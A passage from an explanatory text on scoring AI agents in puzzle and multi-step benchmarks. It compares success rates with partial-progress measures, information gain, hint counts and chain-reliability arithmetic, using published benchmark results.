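Some benchmarks publish several progress scores at once. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, asked agents to research a topic on the web and turn the results into a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each of their 110 tasks has about six checkpoints, and each checkpoint contains several small checks, about 25 per task in all. If a task has C checkpoints, and a run passes kⱼ of the Sⱼ checks in checkpoint j, the four scores are:

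- *Success*, which is 1 if the run passes every check and 0 otherwise.
- *Successful checkpoints*, the share of the C checkpoints in which kⱼ = Sⱼ. A checkpoint with one failed check earns nothing.
- *Checkpoint fraction*, or (1/C) Σⱼ kⱼ/Sⱼ. Each checkpoint earns partial credit, and all checkpoints have equal weight.
- *Step fraction*, or Σⱼ kⱼ ÷ Σⱼ Sⱼ. Every check has equal weight, so a checkpoint with ten checks counts five times as much as one with two.

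The best agent was Perplexity's Comet, an AI browser, running Claude Opus 4.7. Its success rate was 2.7%, but on the same runs it scored 35.4% for successful checkpoints, 70.0% for checkpoint fraction and 64.7% for step fraction. Gill and colleagues show one of Comet's slide decks that scored 0.54 and 0.59 on the two looser measures, checkpoint fraction and step fraction, although its layout made it unusable. The deck scored 0.14 for successful checkpoints, which is closer to how a user would have judged it.

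Strict scores magnify grading errors. The automatic graders agreed with an expert on 82 of 100 sampled checks. If a grader wrongly fails one check, a perfect run counts as a failure under strict scoring, whereas its step fraction on a 25-check task drops by only 0.04.

To apply these rules to the run with the reset, we can group the five steps into two checkpoints. The first, getting the tag, consists of reading the note, decoding it and opening the drawer. The second, getting out, consists of using the machine and entering the code.

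| Scoring rule | Counted at the best moment | Counted at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Share of milestones (step fraction) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Checkpoint fraction | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Successful checkpoints | 0.50 | 0 |
| Half for points, half for completion | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Success | 0 | 0 |

### Stuck agents and hints

A progress score of 0.5 fits an agent that was still advancing when it ran out of moves, and equally one that had been going in circles for an hour. To distinguish them, Gioacchini and colleagues added a *repetition rate*. If Uₜ is the number of different actions the agent has taken by action t, and T is the total number of actions in the run, then

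repetition rate = (t − Uₜ)/(T − 1).

An agent that guesses 1234, 2143, 1234 and 5618 has made four guesses, three of them distinct, so its repetition rate is 1/3. For free-text actions, the evaluator sets a threshold for how similar two actions must be to count as the same.

The researchers gave a GPT-4 agent 15 games of each puzzle, with up to 60 moves per game. In Mastermind, the agent's progress rose to about 55% in the first 22 moves, then stayed flat while it repeated guesses. The researchers then gave the agent a list of its past guesses and asked for a new guess whenever it repeated one. The success rate rose from 47% to 60%, only two more wins, but a trial of 60 games showed a similar gain, from 43% to 62%.

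In ALFWorld, the agent rarely repeated itself and was still making progress at move 60, which suggested that it needed more moves. Doubling the move limit raised success from 86% to 93% in the smaller trial, a difference of one game, and from 83% to 87% in the larger one.

The repetition rate is useful only alongside the progress curve, because a high rate isn't always a bad sign. In lateral thinking puzzles, where the agent asks yes-or-no questions to explain a strange story, the rate reached 81%, but many of the repeats helped narrow down the answer by slightly varying an earlier question.

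Another way to deal with a stuck agent is to give it hints and count them. *EscapeBench* (Qian, Han and colleagues, 2024) does this in 36 text-based escape games. An agent makes progress when it completes a key step or collects a new tool, and it receives a hint after 50 consecutive actions without progress. Because the hints eventually get every agent to the exit, final progress would be the same for all of them, so the paper reports how far the agent got before its first hint, how many hints it used and how many actions it took.

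GPT-4o completed about 25% of the key steps and tool pickups before its first hint, and needed 10.3 hints and 724 actions to finish. People completed 60% before their first hint, and needed 4.3 hints and 258 actions to finish. The shortest solutions took 108 actions on average.

Progress before the first hint depends heavily on where the first hard puzzle is. An agent that gets stuck early receives a low score even if it could have solved everything after that point. The number of hints covers the whole game, so it can differ between agents that made the same progress before their first hint. Qwen2.5-72B and Yi-1.5-34B both completed about 12% before their first hint, but Qwen needed 16.5 hints to finish and Yi needed 24.

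Hint counts also depend on how long the evaluator waits before giving a hint. In a separate experiment with hints, Lim and colleagues stepped in after 30 actions instead of 50 and reported the share of checkpoints that an agent completed with help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with added modules for memory and reasoning, needed help with 19% of the checkpoints. It escaped in 90% of its runs with hints and 22% without them. An evaluator who steps in sooner will usually record more hints and fewer actions, so neither count is comparable between benchmarks with different waiting times.

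### Who chooses the milestones?

In Mastermind and sudoku, the milestones come from the solution, since each correct digit can count as one. For most other tasks, people write the list of milestones, usually the researchers who built the test.

Ma and colleagues had two annotators check a sample from each of nine kinds of task. The annotators found labelling errors in 25% of the sampled text adventures and 10% of the sampled household tasks, but none in five of the nine kinds. These rates are rough because the samples were small. The team corrected the errors it found, along with similar ones elsewhere.

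Writing the lists is also slow. Gill and colleagues estimate 9 to 18 hours of expert work per task, including the grading program. Language models have taken over only part of this work. In 2024, Ma and colleagues found that models couldn't write accurate subgoals. In 2026, Gill and colleagues had Claude Code draft the grading programs, but every draft had mistakes or missing steps that a person had to fix.

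After choosing the milestones, the designer has to weight them. Xu and colleagues give them unequal points. In a task to set up a database server, downloading the code earns 1 point, building the program 3 and starting the server 2. They say the points reflect each milestone's importance, and someone who didn't write the task checks the points for consistency. But they explain the 3 points for building the program by its difficulty, which isn't the same as importance. In the five-step room, for example, entering 3913 at the keypad is both the easiest step and the most important.

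Ma and colleagues instead replaced the uneven weights in an existing set of science tasks with equal ones. Equal weights are also a choice. In the five-step room, they make reading the note, which takes one action and no thought, count as much as working out which number belongs in slot B. ARC-AGI-3 gives later levels more weight than early ones.

The number of milestones matters as much as their weights. Gioacchini and colleagues point out that a score whose only milestone is the solution is the same as the success rate, and that each additional milestone makes the score finer. Ma and colleagues added milestones to a grid game whose original score rose only when the agent found or picked up an object. In their version, walking into another room can also raise the score. The new score reflects smaller advances, but a larger share of it comes from walking.

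Suppose the designer of the five-step room splits "use the machine" into three milestones: pick up the tag, put 2051 into slot A, and put 1862 into slot B and run the machine. The room now has seven milestones. For the run with the reset, best-so-far credit rises from 4/5 (0.80) to 6/7 (0.86) because the agent did all three parts of the machine step. End-state credit falls from 2/5 (0.40) to 2/7 (0.29) because the reset undid all three.

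How a puzzle is split into milestones can change which of two agents scores higher. Suppose agent A always opens the drawer and then stops, while agent B gets through the machine step in half its runs and gets no further than reading the note in the other half. With five milestones, A averages 3/5, or 0.6, and B averages (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5, so A leads. With seven milestones, the same runs give A an average of 3/7, or 0.43, and B an average of (6/7 + 1/7)/2 = 0.5, so B leads.

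## How is progress measured when each move reveals only part of the answer?

In code-breaking and logic puzzles, a score based on resemblance compares the agent's guess or board with the solution, while a score based on knowledge measures how many possible solutions the agent's evidence has ruled out. The two scores can differ widely, even for a very small lock, because a guess can closely resemble the answer while the agent has little idea what the answer is, and a completely wrong guess can reveal the whole answer.

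### The four-bit lock

The lock has four positions, each set to 0 or 1, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible codes. After each guess, it reports how many positions are correct, but not which ones. Suppose the agent starts with 0000. If the reply is "0 correct", every digit is wrong, so the code must be 1111. If the reply is "3 correct", the code contains a single 1, which could be in any of the four positions. If the reply is "2 correct", six codes remain, because there are six ways to place two 1s.

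*Information gain* expresses this narrowing as a number. If all the remaining codes are equally likely, then

information gain = log₂(codes possible before the reply ÷ codes possible after it).

Progress is measured in bits, and each halving of the remaining possibilities equals one bit. The table compares this measure with a score that counts correct digits.

| Reply to 0000 | Codes left | Information gain | Share of digits correct |
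|---|---|---|---|
| 0 correct | 1 | 4 bits | 0 |
| 1 correct | 4 | 2 bits | 0.25 |
| 2 correct | 6 | 1.42 bits | 0.50 |
| 3 correct | 4 | 2 bits | 0.75 |
| 4 correct | 1 | 4 bits | 1 |

The two measures rank the replies to wrong guesses in nearly opposite orders. The digit count gives its lowest score to the only wrong guess that reveals the full code. It also rewards repeating a guess, since an agent that enters 0000 again after "2 correct" scores another 0.50 but learns nothing.

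Information gain mixes skill with luck. Each of the 16 opening guesses gains 2.03 bits on average, so an agent that gains 4 bits on its first guess was only lucky. To judge the choice of a guess, an evaluator can use the *expected* information gain, which is the average over the possible replies, weighted by their probability.

Suppose the reply to 0000 was "3 correct", which leaves four candidates. The agent might now try 1000, which has a one-in-four chance of being the code and otherwise leaves three candidates, for an expected gain of 0.81 bits. Or it might try 1100, which can't be the code but always cuts the candidates to two, a gain of exactly 1 bit. Measured by digits correct, 1000 does better, with an average score of 0.625 against 0.5. Both plans need 2.5 more guesses on average, but starting with 1100 never takes more than three, while starting with 1000 may take four.

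### Mastermind with six symbols

The lock is an extreme case because it has only two symbols, so a wrong digit reveals the right one. *MastermindEval* (Golde, Haller and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard game of Mastermind, which has four positions, six symbols and 6⁴ = 1,296 codes. The game reports how many symbols are in the right place and how many belong in the code but are in the wrong place. A score that counts only symbols in the right place ignores the second number, so a higher score is not always better news.

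Take the guess 1234, with digits from 1 to 6:

- "Two in place, none misplaced" leaves 96 codes, a gain of 3.75 bits. The share of digits in place is 0.5.
- "None in place, none misplaced" leaves 16 codes, a gain of 6.34 bits, because the code must consist of 5s and 6s. The share in place is 0.
- "None in place, four misplaced" leaves 9 codes, a gain of 7.17 bits, because only the order is unknown. The share in place is again 0.

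AgentQuest scores Mastermind by the share of digits in the correct position, so an agent may be learning quickly even while its score stays flat or falls. *LatentGym* (2026) avoids part of this problem by basing its Mastermind reward only on the final guess. An agent can then use earlier guesses as tests without losing reward.

The formula assumes that all codes are equally likely, which may not hold in LatentGym. Its agents play ten games in a row, and the ten codes may share a hidden rule, for example that the digits always ascend. With six digits, only 15 of the 1,296 codes are strictly ascending. An agent that has worked out the rule therefore starts the next game with 15 candidates, while an evaluator using the formula still counts 1,296. *Game of Thought* (2026) points out the same assumption in earlier methods that choose questions by expected information gain.

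### ZebraArena and the price of a clue

Zhao, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *ZebraArena*, apply information gain to logic grids. In these puzzles the solver works out, for example, who lives in which house, what colour it is and which pet lives there. The test proceeds as follows:

1. The program takes a puzzle whose clues allow exactly one solution, and withholds between one and six of them, never more than half. Several arrangements now fit the clues that remain.
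2. The agent reads the remaining clues and asks yes-or-no questions through tool calls. A fact query asks whether, say, house 2 is red. A relation query asks whether one item is next to another, to its left, or in the same house.
3. The environment answers from the stored solution, so every answer is true.
4. A solver program counts the arrangements that still fit all the clues and answers so far.
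5. The agent submits a complete grid, which is either right or wrong.

If Sₜ is the number of arrangements left after call t, the information gain of that call is

IGₜ = log Sₜ₋₁ − log Sₜ.

A call that reduces 12 arrangements to 3 gains 2 bits. The researchers call a query effective if it removes at least one arrangement. They also compare the total number of calls, T, with a theoretical minimum, K*, which they set equal to the number of withheld clues:

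inefficiency ratio = T/K*.

An agent that makes 12 calls to make up for six missing clues has a ratio of 2. These are the results for five of the seven models on the largest puzzles with six clues missing:

| Model | Puzzles solved | Calls per puzzle | Effective calls | Inefficiency ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 26.6 | 13.1 | 4.43 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.2% | 16.3 | 13.1 | 2.71 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.3% | 15.5 | 11.4 | 2.59 |
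| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.5% | 10.3 | 7.3 | 1.71 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 10.2 | 5.8 | 1.69 |

The paper's abstract puts GPT-5's accuracy on hard puzzles at 60%, but its detailed results show 93–100% on the large ones.

The inefficiency ratio is informative only for comparing agents that solve the puzzles about equally often. Llama has the lowest ratio of the five agents because it stopped asking before it had enough evidence. GPT-5 has the highest, and it can be compared with GPT-5-mini because their solve rates are similar. Both needed 13.1 effective calls, but GPT-5 made another 13.5 that ruled out nothing, while GPT-5-mini made about 3.

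K* is also a poor guide to what a good agent could achieve. To finish in K* calls, the agent would normally have to ask about exactly the missing clues, but it doesn't know which clues are missing. A yes-or-no answer gives at most one bit of information on average. If one missing clue leaves eight equally likely arrangements, even a perfect questioner needs three calls on average, so its ratio of calls to K* is 3. K* is not a strict minimum either, because a lucky answer can rule out more arrangements than a withheld clue would have. GPT-5-mini made fewer than two valid calls on about five of the 190 small puzzles with two clues missing, and it solved all of them, either through lucky answers or by guessing.

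An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports this criticism. They told agents their call budget but didn't enforce it. On medium puzzles with four clues missing, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 65.9% without a budget. With a budget of four calls, equal to K*, it averaged no more than four calls and solved 12.1%.

GPT-5, by contrast, cut its average from 14.9 calls to 8.5 when given a budget of 15 on the same kind of puzzle, and it still solved every one. It averaged 7.4 effective calls in both conditions, so the calls it dropped were ones that had ruled out nothing.

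### Evidence collected and evidence understood

The solver that counts the remaining arrangements in ZebraArena draws every possible conclusion from each answer, so the information gain measures how much a perfect reasoner would have learned. An agent may learn less. For example, if it receives "0 correct" from the four-bit lock but fails to see that the code is 1111, its measured information gain is still 4 bits.

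The formula can also underestimate what an agent learns. Suppose the clues already imply that house 2 is red, but the agent hasn't deduced this. If it asks and gets the answer "yes", it has learned something useful, but the formula gives the call 0 bits. Some of GPT-5's apparently wasted calls may have been like this, or may have been checks on conclusions it had already reached.

An agent that fails may have collected too little evidence or may have failed to use what it had. Zhao and colleagues looked for missing evidence by counting runs with fewer than K* valid calls. On the largest puzzles with six clues missing, where K* is six, Gemini 2.5 Pro made too few calls in 37% of its runs and solved none of those puzzles. It solved the puzzle in about a third of the other runs. But six calls are often too few, so many of the remaining failures could also be due to missing evidence. A better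 test is to count the arrangements that were still possible when the agent answered, because if only one was left, the agent had all the evidence it needed.

In one *MastermindEval* test, a program plays Mastermind until the replies allow only one code, then the model gets a single attempt to name it. With four positions and six colours, OpenAI's GPT-4o named the code in 3% of 100 games, while o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, named it in 99%. When GPT-4o played the whole game itself, with up to 12 guesses, it solved 33%. Golde and colleagues suggest that models may need extra guesses to work out a code that the replies have already determined.

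The same gap appears within a single model in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026), where models could ask up to 30 yes-or-no questions to find a secret city among the world's 40 largest. Identifying one of 40 cities takes log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits. With reasoning off, the small model Qwen3-8B gained 4.95 bits per game, equivalent to narrowing the list to about 1.3 cities, but it won only 8% of its 120 games. With reasoning on, it gained the full 5.32 bits and won 94%.

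Two features of the test make the 8% less certain. Another language model, not a solver, decided which cities each answer ruled out, and it may have made mistakes. The agent also had instructions to avoid questions that reveal the target, although it could win only by naming the city. This may have confused the version without reasoning, but the version with reasoning had the same instructions.

Pedrozo and colleagues also used information gain to measure how well the models choose questions. They extracted the questions that each reasoning model had considered and calculated how much information each would have gained. When it saw only the conversation, Qwen3-8B considered almost ten questions per turn and picked the best one 19% of the time. But the best question was determined using the answer it would have received, which the model couldn't know. When the larger Qwen3-30B could see the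 remaining cities, the best question it considered gained 1.40 bits on average. No yes-or-no question has an expected gain above 1 bit, so part of the models' shortfall comes from judging their choices in hindsight.

Evaluators can also ask an agent what it believes. After "3 correct" in the four-bit lock, an agent should give each of the four remaining codes a probability of 25%. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) uses this approach in five two-player games with hidden information. At each decision, three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters were asked what they believed the opponent was hiding. The paper compares their answers with the belief that would be correct if the opponent followed a game-theoretically optimal strategy. It measures the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical beliefs and 1 for beliefs that don't overlap. The distances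 ranged from 0.250 to 0.288. In the lock example, an agent that split its probability evenly between only two of the four codes would be off by 0.5.

The models hardly acted on the beliefs they stated. Where their moves varied with the situation at all, agreement between move and stated belief ranged from 0.04 below chance to 0.19 above it. The researchers asked for the belief in a separate call that described the opponent differently, and they draw no conclusion about what the models believe internally. Even so, a stated belief is a doubtful substitute for watching what the agent does.

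One way to track progress is to look for guesses that earlier replies had ruled out. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) marks these guesses in the record of a Mastermind game. A large number of them suggests that the agent isn't using its evidence. In that system they are always mistakes, because the agent is instructed to stay consistent with every reply. Without such an instruction, an agent can make such a guess deliberately, like the guess 1100 in the four-bit lock.

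All these measures need a list of possible answers or a reference belief. Many tasks have neither, so evaluators count what the agent has looked at instead. *MNIST-PRO* (2026) has agents uncover a hidden image piece by piece, and records how much they uncover and how often they return to places already seen. On the harder level, GPT-5.6 Terra took 61.4 moves per image, and 46.1% of them were revisits, even though it had a map of where it had been. Claude Fable 5 uncovered 77–82% of the drawn strokes across the two levels with few revisits. Coverage measures how thoroughly an agent searched, but a stroke counts as covered even if the agent didn't recognise what it was part of.

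### Pencil Puzzle Bench: the same puzzles with and without a checker

An environment can check the agent's work against the rules instead of answering questions about the solution. Pencil Puzzle Bench does this with a board checker. Waugh tested 51 models on 300 puzzles of 20 types, requiring them to answer in a single reply. Of these models, 48 also tried a smaller set of puzzles, where they could use the checker and start again.

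The published leaderboard shows 27.0% for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning effort in a single reply and 56.0% with the tools, but those scores come from different sets of puzzles, 300 and 84. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 solved 17 (20.2%) without the tools and 47 (56.0%) with them. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking solved more than GPT-5.2 without the tools, 24 (28.6%), but far fewer with them, 28 (33.3%).

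Technical failures make both gains uncertain. Timeouts and other infrastructure errors ended 29 of GPT-5.2's 84 runs with tools and 33 of Claude's, and Waugh counts these runs as unsolved. Of the runs that finished, GPT-5.2 solved 47 of 55 and Claude 28 of 51. Those rates probably overstate both models' performance, as excluding timeouts did in *Puzzling-Bench*. But if every interrupted run had succeeded, GPT-5.2 would have reached 90% and Claude 73%.

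The single-reply results have the same problem. GPT-5.2 lost 132 of its 300 attempts (44%) to errors according to the full results, although the paper's text says 35%. Claude lost only 11. Some of GPT-5.2's improvement may therefore come from splitting one very long request into many shorter ones, which is useful in practice but unrelated to the checker's feedback.

### Why few broken rules need not mean a near solution

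A board checker can count the rules a board breaks, but this count can be badly wrong as a measure of distance to the solution. Waugh suggests using changes in the count as one component of rewards in training.

Counting duplicate numbers can rank an empty sudoku grid above one that is almost solved. The empty grid has no duplicates, while a filled grid with one wrong digit usually has three, one each in the row, the column and the block.

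A board can also be impossible to complete even when no digit repeats in a row, column or block. In a four-by-four sudoku, which uses the digits 1 to 4, an agent might fill the first three cells of the top row with 1, 2 and 3, and put a 4 in the third row of the last column. The top row still needs a 4, but its only empty cell is in a column that already has one, so the agent can't finish without erasing something.

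Waugh's checker tests local rules, such as "no duplicates", before rules about the whole board, such as "every cell must be filled". If the only error it returns is that the board is incomplete, the agent has broken no local rule so far, but its digits may still be wrong.

### What a feedback tool does to the ability being tested

Changing the four-bit lock's feedback changes what it tests. If the feedback is only "right" or "wrong", an agent may need all 16 guesses and mainly has to keep track of those it has made. If the feedback is the number of correct positions, the agent can start at 0000 and change one digit at a time to see whether the number rises or falls, which opens the lock in at most five guesses. If the feedback identifies the wrong positions, the agent only has to flip those digits to open the lock by its second guess.

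A board checker has a similar effect, because it lets the agent try something, read the error and try again, rather than having to keep the whole board in mind, deduce the solution and find its own mistakes. Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026), the page that announced the test, features a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved a puzzle after 214 tool calls and 62 resets. This is evidence that the model can persist and search with a checker, but only weak evidence that it could have deduced the solution.

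Even an agent that never calls the checker gets some of the same feedback. If it stops before solving the puzzle, the test setup automatically replies that the puzzle isn't complete and tells it to keep going. In single-reply mode, a wrong answer is final.

Tools can also keep track of the remaining possibilities for the agent. In one version of the city game, Pedrozo and colleagues showed the agent an updated list of the cities still possible. Qwen3-8B without reasoning won 77% of its games with the list and 8% without it, even though it collected slightly less information with the list (4.80 bits against 4.95). The list made up for the model's failure to work out what the answers implied. It also hid a large difference between two other models. Llama-3.1-8B won 81% of its games without the list and Qwen3-30B without reasoning won 10%, but both won every game with it.

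More detailed feedback may change which model performs better. In *AsymPuzl*, Cadet, Koh and Chin (2025) gave two copies of a model different halves of a puzzle about the positions, shapes and colours of five pieces. The copies had to exchange messages to complete their boards. With no feedback, Claude 3.5 solved 20 of 30 puzzles and OpenAI's OSS-120B solved 16. When each copy was told which positions on its own board were wrong, Claude solved 26 and OSS-120B solved all 30. A lead of four puzzles in 30 is too small to establish either ranking, but OSS-120B's rise from 16 to 30 is hard to attribute to chance.

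Extra detail didn't always help. When each copy of Claude 3.5 was also told which positions were wrong on its partner's board, which it couldn't see, the number of solved puzzles fell from 26 to 11. Cadet and colleagues attribute such drops to too much information without context. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 solved every puzzle under all six kinds of feedback, so the puzzles were too easy to show any effect of feedback on those models.

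## Why can agents complete many steps and still rarely finish?

A long puzzle gives an agent many chances to fail, and a single failure can keep it from finishing. An agent that is reliable at each step can therefore still have a low success rate. That rate depends on the number of steps, whether one failure makes the next more likely, and whether the agent can get around a step it has failed.

### The arithmetic of a chain

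Suppose a puzzle has n steps in a fixed order, each step succeeds with probability p whatever happened before, and the run ends at the first failure. The agent solves the puzzle only if all n steps succeed, so

success rate = pⁿ.

The agent completes step k only if the first k steps all succeed, which has probability pᵏ. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of completed steps, p + p² + … + pⁿ. Dividing the sum by n gives the expected share of the chain that the agent completes before its first failure:

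chain progress = p(1 − pⁿ)/(n(1 − p)).

An evaluator could also test each step separately, starting the agent from a correct position each time. The agent would pass a share p of the steps. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, it scores 90% on separate steps, 40% on chain progress and 12% on success. The table shows how the three scores diverge as the puzzle gets longer.

| Steps in the puzzle | Steps passed separately | Chain progress | Success rate |
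|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 74% | 59% |
| 10 | 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 20 | 90% | 40% | 12% |
| 50 | 90% | 18% | 0.5% |

This agent completes fewer than p/(1 − p) = 9 steps on average, however long the puzzle is. Small gains in reliability have a large effect on success. On the 20-step puzzle, raising p from 0.9 to 0.95 adds only 5 points to the score on separate steps, but it raises chain progress from 40% to 61% and the success rate from 12% to 36%.

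LongPuzzleBench provides a real example of all three scores. In eight of its tests, the agent has to clear ten levels in order, and an unsolved level blocks the rest. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi K3, playing by mouse and keyboard without writing code, solved 92.6% of the levels it reached but cleared all ten in only four of the eight runs. If each of the other four runs stopped at one unsolved level, the agent solved 50 of the 54 levels it reached, or 62.5% of all 80 levels. With p = 0.926 and n = 10, the formulas give 67% for chain progress and 46% for success, close to the agent's 62.5% and 50%, although eight runs are a small sample.

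### AgentEscapeBench: from 5 parts to 25

*AgentEscapeBench*, from May 2026, tests the arithmetic on puzzles with tools. Guo and colleagues generated 270 escape rooms: 60 each with 5, 10, 15 and 20 nodes, and 30 with 25 nodes, where a node is a tool or an object. A program builds each room backwards. It picks the final tool, adds a tool or object that can supply each of its inputs, then does the same for each added tool until the room has enough nodes. It then computes the one correct answer by running all the tools in order.

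In one ten-node room, the agent had to remove invisible characters from a passphrase, use it to open a compressed file, find the shortest route through the map inside, and pass the route's length to other tools. One output can feed several tools, so the room is a branching graph. After a failed call, the environment shows the agent which inputs were right and which were wrong.

Guo and colleagues report three measures. Besides the success rate, there is a sub-problem rate, the average share of nodes that a run resolves, and a discovery rate, the average share of initially hidden nodes that it uncovers. They tested sixteen models with one run per room. People used the same interface, with one attempt per room. Only three models tried the largest rooms:

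| | Solved, 5 nodes | Solved, 25 nodes | Sub-problems resolved, 25 nodes | Hidden nodes found, 25 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.3% | 80.0% | 86% | 95.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 60.0% | 82% | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.7% | 43.3% | 71% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 13.3% | 74% | 74.7% |

If a step were equally easy in rooms of every size, solving a 25-node room would be like solving five 5-node rooms in a row. Claude solved 90% of the 5-node rooms, so it should have solved 0.9⁵ = 59% of the 25-node rooms, and it solved 60%. People solved 80% instead of the predicted 92%, GPT-5.4 solved 43% instead of 84%, and Gemini solved 13% instead of 65%. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini, each step became less reliable as the room grew.

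The chain formula can also be run in reverse to predict progress from the success rate at 25 nodes. It predicts that Claude would resolve 78% of sub-problems, GPT-5.4 67% and Gemini 41%. The predictions for Claude and GPT-5.4 are within five points of the measured rates, but Gemini resolved 74%.

Agents can make much more progress in a branching room than in a chain, because the first failure in a chain ends the run, whereas an agent that fails at one tool in a branching room can carry on elsewhere. In the extreme case, 24 tools would be independent of one another and the last tool would depend on all of them. An agent that resolved each node 92% of the time would then have a sub-problem rate of about 92% but solve only 13% of the rooms.

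But all three models had the same rooms, so the branches alone can't explain why Gemini differs from GPT-5.4. Gemini got further in the rooms it failed. If solved rooms count as fully resolved, Gemini resolved about 70% of the nodes in its failed rooms, and GPT-5.4 resolved about 49% in its own. That is why Gemini is three points ahead on sub-problems even though it solved 4 of the 30 rooms and GPT-5.4 solved 13. The nine-room gap is unlikely to be chance alone, but a three-point gap on 30 rooms could easily be. It is safer to conclude that the two agents made about the same progress but had very different success rates, which readers couldn't see if a benchmark published only one of the measures.

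### Solving a puzzle without the reference steps

In the smallest rooms, some success rates are higher than the sub-problem rates. GPT-5.4 solved 96.7% of the five-node rooms but resolved only 92% of their nodes, while people solved 98.3% of the rooms and resolved 96% of the nodes. Both must therefore have solved some rooms without resolving every node. GPT-5.4 must have left at least a dozen of the 290 nodes in its 58 solved rooms unresolved.

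Guo and colleagues don't explain this, but their ten-node example suggests how it can happen. The passphrase had no invisible characters in it, so the cleaning tool returned it unchanged. Another tool converted a number from base 10 to base 10. The final tool raised 1 to a power and took the remainder after a division, so the answer was 1 whatever the tools for the exponent returned. The agent used every tool anyway, but one that noticed these coincidences might have skipped several nodes and still submitted the right answer.

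Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured skipped steps directly in *The Amazing Agent Race*. Their 1,400 puzzles use riddles to lead the agent through Wikipedia without ever naming the pages. The agent collects facts, passes them to tools that look up data such as elevation or rainfall, and combines the results into a single digit. In 600 of the puzzles, the path splits and rejoins. For example, the agent has to look up both a city's elevation and the number of nearby places of a certain kind, then combine the two. The evaluators record whether the digit is right, what share of the required pages the agent opened, and in what share of the tool stages it called every expected tool.

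The best agents got about 37% of the digits right. A random guess is right 10% of the time, so an agent that guessed whenever it was stuck could have reached 37% by working out only 30% of the digits.

On the puzzles with splits, 14–21% of runs, depending on the agent, ended with the right digit although the agent had opened fewer than 30% of the required pages. Luck can't explain all of these runs, because guessing on every run would have produced the right digit only 10% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that the agents in these runs got about 61% of the intermediate values right, and concluded that the agents had inferred the tool inputs from the clues. For example, if a riddle describes a city clearly enough, an agent can look up the city's elevation without opening the page about it. Some of these runs were probably still lucky guesses.

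Skipped steps and guesses may also explain why success in this test falls more slowly with length than the chain arithmetic predicts. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, solved 45.0% of the easiest puzzles, which average about 6 steps, and 31.5% of the hardest, which average about 28. If every step were necessary and equally hard, 45% on the short puzzles would imply less than 3% on the long ones. Guessing a digit in every failed run would raise that prediction to only about 12%.

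### An average that few runs resemble

*PuzzleWorld* uses a progress score that gives credit for skipped steps. The benchmark has 667 puzzles from Puzzled Pint, a monthly puzzle hunt, and people wrote a reference solution for each, with 5.4 steps on average. The model answers in text, and a judge model, GPT-4o, checks whether the answer contains each reference step. The score, called stepwise accuracy, is the position of the last step the judge found, divided by the number of steps. An answer that contains only the fourth of five steps scores 0.8. A solver who guesses CASTLE with two clues unsolved, as in the chess puzzle described earlier, scores 1. On 20 puzzles, the judge's scores differed from people's by 0.08 on average.

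Gemini 3 Pro had the best results mentioned earlier, solving 18% of puzzles with 40% stepwise accuracy. OpenAI's o3 solved 14.2% with 39.8% stepwise accuracy. That average does not describe a typical run, because o3 scored 0 on most puzzles. If "most" means more than half, o3 must have averaged about 80% or more on the rest. So it usually either missed the first step or came close to the end.

People who had never been to a puzzle hunt solved 13.9% of the puzzles, about the same as o3, but their stepwise accuracy was only 23.1%. If each solved puzzle counts as 100% stepwise accuracy, their failed attempts average 11%, compared with 30% for o3. Part of this gap may come from how much each wrote down, since the judge can credit only steps that appear in the explanation.

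o3 solved 18.5% of the easy puzzles and 9.6% of the hard ones, but its stepwise accuracy was almost the same on both, at 40.6% and 39.7%. If each solved puzzle counts as 100% accurate, its failed attempts got slightly further on the hard puzzles (33% on average) than on the easy ones (27%).

Progress can also rise while success stays the same. PuzzleWorld trained a small model, InternVL3-8B, on the reference solutions to four-fifths of the puzzles and tested it on the rest. Stepwise accuracy rose from 4.8% to 11.0%, but the model solved 0.76% of the test puzzles, or about one puzzle, both before and after training. The chain arithmetic predicts only a very small gain in success. On a five-step puzzle, chain progress of 11% corresponds to a step reliability of about 0.36 and a success rate of 0.6%. The result doesn't show whether a gain in stepwise accuracy is an early sign of later success.

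### Steps that pass and fail together

The arithmetic so far treats steps as independent. Many puzzle tests can't check this assumption, because an agent that fails a step never reaches the next. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) allows a check because the evaluators grade each step even if the agent failed the previous one. Each of its 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 programming requests on one codebase, and every step starts from the code the agent itself left behind. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua, then upgrades it release by release to version 5.5.

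Nine models attempted each task four times. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing 56.8% of the steps and completing 18.5% of the tasks. The median task has eight steps. If Claude passed each of them independently with probability 0.568, it would complete such a task about 1% of the time. Its actual completion rate was far higher because its passes were concentrated in the same runs. Across all nine models, Zeng and colleagues found that agents passed 70.2% of the steps that followed a passed step and 14.1% of those that followed a failed one.

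One explanation is that failures cause further failures. Most of the graders retest earlier behaviour, so a fault that the agent doesn't repair can make it fail later steps as well. But the same pattern would appear without any such effect if some tasks were easier than others. Suppose half the runs are on easy tasks, where each step passes with probability 0.9, half are on hard tasks, where each step passes with probability 0.1, and the steps within a task are independent. Across all runs, a step passes 82% of the time after a pass and 18% of the time after a failure, because a task is more likely to be easy if the previous step passed.

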